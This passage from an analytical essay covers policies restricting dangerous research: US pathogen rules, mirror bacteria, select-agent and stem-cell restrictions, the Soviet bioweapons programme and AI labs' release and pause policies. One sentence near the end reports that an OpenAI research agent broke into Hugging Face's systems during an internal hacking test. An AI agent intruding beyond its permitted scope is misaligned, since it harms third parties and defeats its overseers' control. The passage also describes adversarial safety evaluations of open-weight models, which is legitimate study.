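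When it is unclear whether research falls into a prohibited category, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. NIH head Jay Bhattacharya wrote that funding agencies would no longer be evaluating their own work. Critics had complained about NIH's double role since the H5N1 votes, and the independent review answers that complaint.

The drafters admit in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. Without one, they use conditions on federal grants to restrict as much of it as they can. A university that takes federal money for life sciences has to check all its research in that field, including privately funded projects, and report the dangerous ones each year. If it breaks the rules, it can lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged"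 to set up similar oversight. They are warned that not doing so may count against them if they apply later, but that matters little to a company that never intends to apply.

The policy relies mainly on reporting for private research. The 2025 order called for a strategy and draft legislation within 180 days, but the 2026 policy says a working group "will" explore the options. For foreign research, the policy prohibits funding in countries of concern, requires American standards elsewhere, and encourages everyone in the world to stop. It contains no estimate of how much research would continue under other funders.

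Critics disagreed about whether the policy was too strict. Lipsitch, by now at Stanford and still in favour of stronger controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage all research on infectious diseases. Allen Segal of ASM said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy was a step towards getting the rest of the world to meet American standards. But he thought the government should invest in facilities and training at home instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent illness.

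The policy mostly exempts computational work, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, but it applies once they propose to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology but have not banned it. A design could therefore spread to laboratories the policy doesn't cover, although making a working pathogen from it would still take materials and skill.

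According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the flagged projects will stay suspended until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The policy allows 90 days to create the body, but it gives the deadline for the guidance as 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so the suspension could run into January 2027 even if every deadline is met. Fourteen months into the suspension, there were rules, but researchers still had no way to get a harmless project cleared.

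The 40 suspensions, compared with the four proposals reviewed in seven years under the 2017 rules, show how much the reach of a restriction depends on how officials define dangerous research. A narrow definition gives few scientists a reason to move but may miss dangerous work. Broadening it catches more of that work but also restricts many harmless projects, whose scientists then have a good reason to look for private or foreign money.

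### Mirror bacteria

The bans described so far came after somebody had shown that the dangerous work was possible. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists proposed in *Science* a ban on creating mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Such bacteria would build their proteins from right-handed amino acids and their DNA from left-handed sugars, the mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use.

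The scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because they detect infections partly by the shapes of molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack it either. If it could find enough food that does not depend on handedness, it might spread through the environment, where nobody could recall it, and cause lethal infections in many species. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells before they changed their minds.

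"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that making a mirror organism was at least ten years away and would require large investments and major technical advances. It recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be so dangerous. It did not propose stopping research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

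The replication argument is unusually weak for mirror bacteria. Nobody is close to making one, so others have no first success to learn from, and a ban that holds would prevent one. The project would be expensive, and a mirror bacterium would threaten its makers as much as anyone else. Nature is very unlikely to produce one, so the work couldn't be justified as preparation for a natural outbreak. A group that wanted to be first would also have to persuade a funder to pay for years of work that leading people in the field had called a danger to all life.

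The argument could become stronger as related work advances. Scientists may learn to build ordinary cells from scratch, and drug companies may make larger mirror-image molecules more cheaply. Each step would leave less for a reckless group to do alone. A ban on the final step would then resemble the fixed limits that Toner thinks get harder to enforce every year. Governments might also have to decide which earlier steps to restrict.

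虎嗅网 reports that some scientists consider a ban premature. Premature bans usually block useful research, but little current research depends on a complete mirror bacterium. A vague ban could still discourage harmless work on mirror molecules, just as the 2025 suspension stopped harmless work on tuberculosis. The condition for lifting a ban is also harder to meet than the one set in 1974. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror-image molecules, but they cannot check how a whole organism would behave in the wild without making one.

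The United States adopted part of the proposal in July 2026, when a new policy included creating mirror organisms among the research the government will not fund. At that point, no government had formally outlawed the work. A privately funded company could still try to make a mirror bacterium, but if the estimate of at least ten years is right, legislators have time to outlaw the work before a company succeeds.

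## What happened after biological restrictions

The people who wrote these rules had to guess whether dangerous research would stop, slow down, cost more or move elsewhere. Researchers have since tried to measure the effects of American restrictions by counting scientific papers. Two of their studies, one on laws about who may possess dangerous pathogens and one on limits on stem-cell funding, include a comparison group, which gives some idea of what would have happened without the restriction. Neither study can detect secret work, and neither measures how restrictions affect experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

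### Laws on possessing dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection, which believed he ran a laboratory. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that no law prohibited anyone from acquiring the bacterium, and that Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received any pathogen or toxin listed as a select agent.

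In 2001, a laboratory that only kept a select agent did not have to register. After mailed anthrax spores killed five people that year, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax and got one that was probably incomplete. Together, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a second law in 2002 required registration, background checks and inspections, and barred some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing select agents.

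Some scientists feared that the laws would hold back research on treatments and vaccines, and a few prominent ones said they would abandon the field. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues looked for signs of this in published research on anthrax and the Ebola virus. They compared research from before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control.

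The research continued. The number of papers a year rose, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. But each paper cost much more. The table gives the figures Morse reports from the study and the increase in cost they imply.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
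| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control organism also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If their costs would otherwise have risen in the same proportion as the control's, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

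Even these smaller figures may be too high. Morse says the study did not account for the price of laboratory animals, the expense of animal studies in high-containment laboratories, or changes in the kind of research. He had some reason to defend the rules, since he worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which enforces them, and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version. But his objections are sound. American biodefence funding also rose by billions of dollars after 2001, according to Rappert. A new laboratory spends money for years before it publishes much, so papers per dollar would probably have fallen even without a new law.

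The extra money also makes it hard to tell whether the laws alone would have driven scientists to other fields or countries, because the government made the work more burdensome while paying many more people to do it. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. American scientists collaborated less with foreign ones on anthrax after the laws, but not on Ebola.

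There is even less evidence on whether the laws prevented attacks. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents, and none involved theft. That is consistent with the laws working, but thefts may have been just as rare before. The laws also do little to stop a trained person from collecting organisms from nature, and background checks may not catch an insider. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters had probably come from a federal laboratory.

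### Limits on stem-cell funding

The stem-cell restriction limited federal funding rather than access. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos, which many Americans opposed. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund embryonic stem-cell research only on existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines.

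In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured what happened next. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy, and noted whether each came from the United States or elsewhere. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem-cell research, and a stem-cell laboratory could not easily switch to RNA interference. The American share of research on RNA interference therefore gives an estimate of what the American share of stem-cell research would have been without the policy.

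By this measure, American stem-cell research was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

A 59% shortfall is measured against the number of papers Americans would have been expected to publish without the policy, not the number they published before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference before the policy. Later, foreign scientists publish 200 a year in each field, and Americans publish 200 on RNA interference but only 82 on stem cells. American stem-cell output is then 59% below the expected 200 but only 18% below its earlier level, so much of the shortfall is growth that did not happen.

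The recovery came from the scientists with the most alternatives to federal funding. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average and then recovered almost completely, while output at other American institutions fell by 46% and recovered only in part. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, while the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. The first state grants arrived in December 2005, too late to have started the recovery.

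Other scientists worked with foreign partners. Papers written entirely by Americans declined the most, while papers by Americans and foreigners together dropped in 2001 but not significantly afterwards. This is some evidence that research moved abroad, though more through collaboration than emigration. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in worldwide stem-cell output relative to RNA interference research. This is consistent with foreign laboratories making up the American shortfall, but the estimate is based on 16 core papers and is too uncertain to establish that they did.

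It is also uncertain how much of the decline the policy caused. American output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, and papers published that year mostly described work begun before Bush's announcement in August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to doubt about what the new president would do. Scientists may avoid a field because they expect a restriction, so a study that measures only from the date a rule begins can miss part of its effect. Furman and colleagues' method also misses any new line of stem-cell research that did not cite the original papers.

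Stem-cell research is an imperfect comparison for dangerous research. Most scientists in the field disagreed with the policy, donors were eager to pay for possible cures, and governments in Britain, Israel and Singapore allowed the work. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus more transmissible would find fewer donors, more colleagues who objected, and fewer laboratories with suitable containment. This suggests that stem-cell research was easier to displace than dangerous research would be. But a government that wanted a weapon could pay for dangerous work in secret, and counts of published papers would not reveal it.

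A 59% shortfall is a large effect if a restriction is meant to reduce a field's total output, but a restriction meant to stop anyone from making a particular virus fails if a single laboratory succeeds. The laboratories most likely to succeed first are well funded and well connected, and such laboratories got round the stem-cell policy most easily. The average effect therefore probably overstates how long a funding limit would delay the first success.

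The work that moved did not go to obviously less careful people either, though the study did not measure how carefully anyone worked. Harvard kept its privately funded laboratories separate from its federally funded ones, as the rules required. The displacement would be more worrying if the new funders had wanted fewer safeguards.

### The Soviet programme

We can't learn much from studies of civilian research about a government that wants a weapon. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and in April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The Soviet Union nevertheless went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. One could argue from this that a ban only gives an advantage to whoever is willing to cheat.

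The Soviet programme dated from about 1928, and the decision to enlarge it came before anyone had signed the convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places that decision, which involved using the new techniques of genetic engineering, between 1969 and 1971. A secret order followed in 1971. The convention could have prompted the expansion only if Soviet leaders were anticipating the treaty. The scientists' pause on recombinant DNA did not prompt it, because the weapons work was already under way before the Asilomar meeting of 1975, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

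Nixon's decision is a more plausible cause, because it came at about the right time. But Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had stopped. If the decision had encouraged them by leaving the field open, one would expect them to have argued that they could now get ahead. Zilinskas describes them mostly arguing that they had to keep up. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so their country had to do the same. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, probably claimed that the Americans had moved the work into companies and universities.

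The United States had encouraged this suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", and it may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Much as in Glover's spiral, a false forecast about a rival helped to justify a real programme, though here the rival was partly responsible for the forecast.

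The expansion also had a domestic cause. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with influence over the Soviet leadership, wanted his country to catch up with Western biology, and a weapons programme was the surest way to get money. He is reported to have said that if scientists offered the Party ten drugs nobody would support them, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal. Former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate of the new programme. If the United States had kept making biological weapons, he would still have had the same motive, and a stronger argument for the programme.

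Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought the existing biological weapons programme was ineffective and unnecessary for a country with nuclear missiles. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons might have strengthened this view slightly, though evidently not enough for it to prevail.

The evidence for all of this is thin. The Soviet documents are still classified, and most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in the programme's civilian branch, who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Zilinskas has to infer what Smirnov and the General Staff were thinking. The timing is good evidence that the convention did not cause the original decision, but the programme ran for about twenty more years, and nobody knows how large it would have become without the convention. The convention may have enlarged the programme by making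 an American response less likely, or limited it by forcing its staff to work in extreme secrecy.

The convention did affect the countries that obeyed it. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that after 1969 and 1972 Western governments "went to sleep" to the possibility that others were developing biological weapons. They closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and moved or retired the people who understood the subject. A restriction can therefore harm defence, even if it displaces no work, when those who accept it assume that everyone else has too. Governments could have avoided this by continuing to look for weapons elsewhere after giving up their own.

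The Soviet case supports the first premise of the replication argument, since a determined rival did build what the United States had given up, but it gives little support to the conclusion. Soviet weapons developers often copied American technology, and they seem to have used American biological weapons reports that the government declassified in the 1970s. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design. The United States reclassified many of the reports in 2001, but it could not recall copies that had circulated for decades. Continuing the American programme would have given the Soviet Union more to copy, and keeping the old reports secret might have given it less.

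### Why copying an experiment is difficult

The Soviet bioweapons programme was slow despite its enormous resources. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that Soviet scientists at three institutes took 20 years to develop an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. Preparing anthrax and smallpox weapons for large-scale production took about five years and needed large teams, including the people who had designed the original strains. The American programme also had failures, including a toxin weapon that lost some of its potency when released.

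Much of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge. In 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced that they had made a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. Their paper had only two sentences about getting the genome into the cell. In interviews, they said this step had failed for two years and the scientist responsible had asked to change projects. When a colleague sat beside her and tried to do exactly what she did, with the same chemicals, he got 20 successes to her 2,000.

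Scientists who have trained with the experts cannot always repeat the work elsewhere. A researcher who had spent six years in the New York laboratory that synthesised poliovirus could not repeat his work after moving back to Belgium. The New York team attributed its success partly to keeping its routines, materials and staff the same.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite drug companies that failed to reproduce published research. Amgen could not confirm 89% of the findings in 53 major cancer papers, and Bayer could not confirm about two thirds of the studies it checked. These figures are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge because some of the original findings may have been wrong, and no amount of skill would have reproduced those. That doubt does not apply to a dangerous virus that already exists, since it is known to be possible.

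Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example of a terrorist organisation that tried biological weapons and failed. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper from the American think tank CSIS, recounts that the group made several attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Aum had millions of dollars but fewer than two dozen technical members. It completed many of the steps, but its biological attacks did not work.

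Aum's failure is good evidence that money and determination are not enough to carry out a biological attack, but it is a single case and little evidence about whether any restriction stopped the group. Aum also had a substitute, as other groups that want to kill people can turn to chemicals or explosives when biology proves too hard. Preventing a biological attack therefore may not prevent an attack, but restriction may still save many lives if the substitute, unlike an epidemic, cannot spread from person to person.

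CSIS uses Aum in a comparison meant to show how far the barriers have fallen. The American weapons programme in the Second World War employed about 4,500 people, and the Japanese one about 3,000. Aum had far fewer, and the horsepox synthesis cost only about $100,000. The barriers probably have fallen, but the projects achieved different things. The wartime programmes were trying to supply armies, Aum did not produce a working weapon, and the horsepox team were expert virologists who made a virus and did not need to turn it into a weapon.

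In several other cases, other laboratories did achieve comparable results. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams submitted similar H5N1 results within months of each other. After an American laboratory isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, only a handful of groups elsewhere had the necessary expertise. Within a decade, scientists in China, South Korea and Singapore were making significant contributions.

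The laboratories that succeeded usually had experience in the field or ties to others working in it. Both H5N1 teams had long experience with influenza and funding from the same American agency. In stem cell research, the American pioneer had long collaborated with an Israeli scientist who became a leader in the field, and the main Australian group worked with one in Singapore. Skill seems to spread more easily through people than through papers. This makes replication fairly likely where several expert groups share a goal, and much less likely for a small group of outsiders.

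These examples are not a representative sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often replication succeeds. Laboratories seldom publish failed attempts, and weapons programmes hide both successes and failures. Analysts remember Aum because it also carried out a notorious chemical attack, and a group that gave up early might never have been noticed.

The need for tacit knowledge weakens the claim that anybody can soon repeat a dangerous experiment, but it also weakens the case for keeping a paper secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye draw the second conclusion. They think people exaggerated the danger of the H5N1 papers, and they criticise the NSABB for not interviewing the scientists and technicians who did the laboratory work. If a written method is of little use without years of practice, withholding it may achieve little and hinder scientists who could use it well.

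That conclusion goes too far if it treats every reader as a novice. A paper that is useless to an amateur may save an experienced team two years of failed attempts. Secrecy therefore probably delays people with nearly enough skill the most, and how many of them there are matters more than whether a paper is a complete set of instructions. Reviewers could estimate the size of this group by asking the experimenters which steps failed, how long each took to fix, and how many other laboratories had the same experience.

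If skill is the main barrier, it makes sense to consider who trains and hires whom, and who has access to specialised laboratories and materials. Limits on these also have drawbacks, since the same training produces vaccine developers. They would become less useful if AI could supply the missing skill, so researchers have started testing whether AI models help novices in the laboratory.

### Whether defences could be ready in time

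Delays from biological restrictions have ranged from months to a few years, while defences have taken from months to decades to develop. The table compares some examples.

| Delay or defence | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Delay: full publication of the H5N1 papers | 5 to 7 months |
| Defence: COVID-19 vaccine, from gene sequence to authorisation in Britain | 11 months |
| Delay: flu researchers' voluntary moratorium | 1 year |
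| Defence: American controls on shipping dangerous pathogens, from the plague order to rules in force | 2 years |
| Delay: American funding pause of 2014 | 3 years |
| Defence: newer American smallpox vaccine, from order to licence | 7 years |
| Defence: Ebola vaccine, from success in monkeys to approval | 14 years |

On these figures, a vaccine developed as quickly as the COVID-19 vaccines would have been ready well within the funding pause, but not within the delay to the H5N1 papers. But COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, governments spent billions of dollars, and the virus was spreading so widely that trials could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. Nobody can run such a trial against a virus that exists only in a laboratory. Researchers would have to rely on animals and on the immune responses of volunteers, and would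 not learn how well the vaccine protected people until an outbreak had begun.

The Ebola vaccine took much longer, largely for reasons unrelated to the science. It protected monkeys in 2005, but few people were willing to pay for large human trials until the West African epidemic began in late 2013. Regulators approved it in 2019. If a government wants to use a delay to develop a vaccine, it has to commit the money at the start, because one year with funded trials is worth much more than three years without them.

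Stockpiles can be built more quickly if a suitable vaccine already exists. The United States ordered its newer smallpox vaccine in 2000 and licensed it in 2007, but could stockpile doses for emergency use before it was licensed. The vaccine reserves that Inglesby called limited in 2018 therefore depend more on manufacturing and budgets than on discovering new vaccines. Reserves also expire, and a government has to keep paying for them even when there is no emergency. If it builds a reserve during a delay and later lets it lapse, the delay will only have postponed its exposure.

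Support for faster vaccines has not been steady either. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on vaccines made with messenger RNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines. The department said it would favour other kinds of vaccine. Messenger RNA vaccines can be redesigned quickly once scientists know a virus's gene sequence, so the decision probably made it harder to build a defence within a short delay. It also shows that the time needed to build a defence can increase as well as decrease.

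Legal defences can also be slow. The rules on shipping select agents came about two years after the plague order of 1995, even though a highly publicised case had exposed the problem. Those rules did not cover possession, and that gap remained until new laws followed the anthrax letters. The rules implementing those laws replaced the old ones in 2003, almost eight years after the order. Morse notes that officials added the SARS virus to the select agent list in 2013, a decade after the epidemic.

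Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an attractive defence because companies can start before a dangerous result exists, without having to predict the next experiment. The same system can also protect against many pathogens. The American government issued its first guidance on screening in 2010, so companies and officials have had far longer to put it in place than any of the delays in the table. Yet CSIS found in 2025 that screening was still uneven across the industry.

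CSIS also criticised screening for relying on lists. The American list then had 63 regulated agents and toxins, or about 150 counting those under export control. Comparing orders with a list can catch known threats, but it may miss a new sequence that works in a similar way. CSIS recommended screening that also predicts what a sequence does. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for stricter requirements and for companies to share data about suspicious customers.

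*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal article, explains that the American select-agent rules still cover a virus's synthetic DNA only when it makes up a complete infectious genome, so other sequences of concern fall outside them. Companies may choose to screen for those sequences, but a customer refused by one can try another. Screening by most companies is therefore of limited use while a few do not screen, just as one journal's refusal to publish a paper is of limited use if another will accept it. Legislators could close this gap in the law now, without any scientific breakthrough.

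## How AI developers have used the argument in their own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy on when they will train or release a dangerous model, and both policies now depend partly on what competitors do. The NSABB's guides for biologists served much the same purpose but did not tell reviewers to consider whether another laboratory would soon get the same result. Another difference is that the companies that write the AI policies also build the models and sell access to them.

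### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only the smallest because it feared that people would use the others to write fake news, impersonate people in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November, 264 days after the announcement by Commey's count. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

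OpenAI hoped to learn from each version before releasing the next, and to give others time to prepare. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI shared the unreleased models with four research partners, who studied how extremists might use them, how readily people believed their output, how to detect it, and what biases it contained. The American government had failed to arrange this kind of controlled access for the H5N1 papers. But each agreement took extensive negotiation, even though OpenAI had only four partners. The paper also warns that the chance of a leak grows with the number of partners.

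When the delay ended, OpenAI did not consider its detector accurate enough to serve as a defence on its own. The detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, and OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. It released the largest model anyway, partly to help other people work on detection.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet released a full-size version. Several other developers had chosen to hold back their own largest models. Later that month Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, published a full-size replica. *OpenGPT-2*, written with their supervisors, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The replica came out about six months after OpenAI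 announced GPT-2 and more than two months before OpenAI released the full-size original.

This is strong evidence that withholding the largest model could not keep it scarce for long. However, the students adapted code from GROVER, a similar model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its smaller models. OpenAI had also published a paper on how GPT-2 worked. Because OpenAI had released most of what a competent group needed to replicate the model, the episode does not show how long this would have taken if OpenAI had kept the method secret too.

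Another student, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 but decided not to release it after talking to other researchers. He acknowledged in *Addendum* that his model performed significantly worse, although it was identical in most technical details, so matching GPT-2's size was not enough to show that a replication had succeeded.

Several groups could release a replica, so only one had to be willing for a release to happen, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The Brown team reasoned that their work was "not unique" and many others could do the same, and that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. The first reason is a replication argument and the second is a claim about defence. Leahy could also have used the first reason, but chose not to release a replica.

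OpenAI's most useful lesson was how little it had known about other laboratories' plans and progress. Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement, OpenAI was unsure whether other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems, or how quickly. Even during the staged release, it was largely unable to find out how far the replication efforts had got. The Brown team had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers with technical questions, but failed. Solaiman and colleagues recommend that laboratories set up ways to talk to one another about unpublished work, because the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on what the others decide.

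They also concluded that the delay mainly affected people with low or moderate skills and resources. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some people discussing misuse of GPT-2, most of them with little technical understanding, but no sign that they were carrying it out. It could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing. The lack of visible misuse is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence of how fast a model can spread once it has been described than of whether delaying a dangerous model prevents harm.

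### Marginal risk and gpt-oss

OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it published two under the name gpt-oss. By then several companies, many of them Chinese, offered capable open-weight models, so OpenAI could ask how much marginal risk its own models would pose.

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so testing only the released version would miss much of the danger. OpenAI therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. The company's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High". For biology, that level means giving people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

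OpenAI also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, existing open models came close to the retrained gpt-oss without being retrained themselves. OpenAI concluded that the release would not advance these capabilities much.

Only the comparison with other open models is a replication argument. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below the High level would have supported release even if no other company had released an open model. Since gpt-oss passed both tests, the case does not show whether OpenAI would have released a model above that level because a rival's was just as capable.

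The comparison was cautious in one way, since OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of its own model with rival models as released. But it may have understated the difference, because test scores do not measure how many people can afford to run a model. A model that only equals its rivals in biology can still give more people the capability if it needs much less hardware. According to Commey, the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes.

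### How each release lowers the bar

Each time a developer releases a model, it changes the baseline for the next developer. Suppose every company follows a rule that it may release a model if this raises the risk of a catastrophe by no more than 10% above what existing models already allow. After ten such releases, the risk could be 2.6 times its starting level without anyone breaking the rule. Two companies could cause this increase by alternating releases, each using the other's latest model as its baseline.

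Something similar happened on a small scale with GPT-2. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The second-smallest version, which OpenAI had released in May, scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI was more inclined to release the largest because it scored only 0.19 points above the version already public, but it scored 0.84 points above the May version. Someone who looks only at the latest step will find each release easier to justify than the whole series.

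The obvious remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, partly does this. It defines High biological capability relative to the tools available in 2021, so later models from other companies do not make that threshold harder to reach. But when OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a High model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk from similar models that other companies have deployed, and that baseline changes with every release.

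A moving baseline is partly justified, because withholding a model protects fewer people once a rival has given everyone the same dangerous capability. But each developer can truthfully say that its own addition to the risk was small, and no developer is responsible for the total. A government could measure the total increase in risk from a fixed date and act before it became intolerable, as it can with pollution.

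### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The same framework, which OpenAI revised in April 2025, has a clause for the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. "Critical" is the level above High, for capabilities that could create an entirely new kind of threat. OpenAI says that such a release could greatly increase the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only under these conditions:

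- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. But it is much stricter than the usual replication argument, because OpenAI has to confirm that somebody else has already built the system, not just predict that somebody will. In 2018, Noyce and Evans argued that other scientists could make horsepox without their paper, but nobody else had made it, so they could not have met this condition.

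The comparison with the rival is the weak point. Suppose a company's safeguards would score 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's score 2. The company could cut its own to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but the condition only requires safeguards better than the rival's, however poor those are. The requirement not to increase overall risk would have to prevent a large cut, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met that requirement. It would be harder to justify going below a fixed minimum for each kind of danger.

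The clause also makes no distinction between attackers, though a safeguard that no longer hinders a state may still stop an amateur.

### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing a model's risks to an acceptable level, and to pausing if it could not. But the October 2024 version let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, arguing that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

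Anthropic and OpenAI put the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has built or released a dangerous system before it relaxes its safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable systems, but only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close behind. The two provisions cover different decisions, but if neither company knows how close its rivals are, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards while Anthropic is free to continue. OpenAI's experience in 2019 suggests that companies often don't know.

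Anthropic predicts that its competitors would not slow down if it did, and judges that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That judgement is correct only if the company is more careful than those who would replace it, and if the benefits of its research and example outweigh the harm it does by competing.

In November 2026 critics attacked that judgement in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than a thousand people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so their objections probably differed.

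If Anthropic is racing, it is one of the competitors that other companies cite when they explain why they cannot stop. It would then be part of the spiral that Glover described, even though it was complaining about that spiral. A firm promise to pause might have reassured any rival that preferred joint restraint. Critics still have to show that others would have slowed down if Anthropic had stopped. The number of signatures is no evidence of that, and the behaviour of a company that did stop is more informative.

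### OpenAI's pauses

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was an OpenAI research model, running with reduced safeguards during an internal hacking test. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In that case, the *Preparedness Framework* required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

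OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. In this part of training, developers reward a model for doing tasks successfully. The largest planned training run remained on hold after the two weeks. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, so the pause was narrower than "halt further development" suggests. Fortune (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

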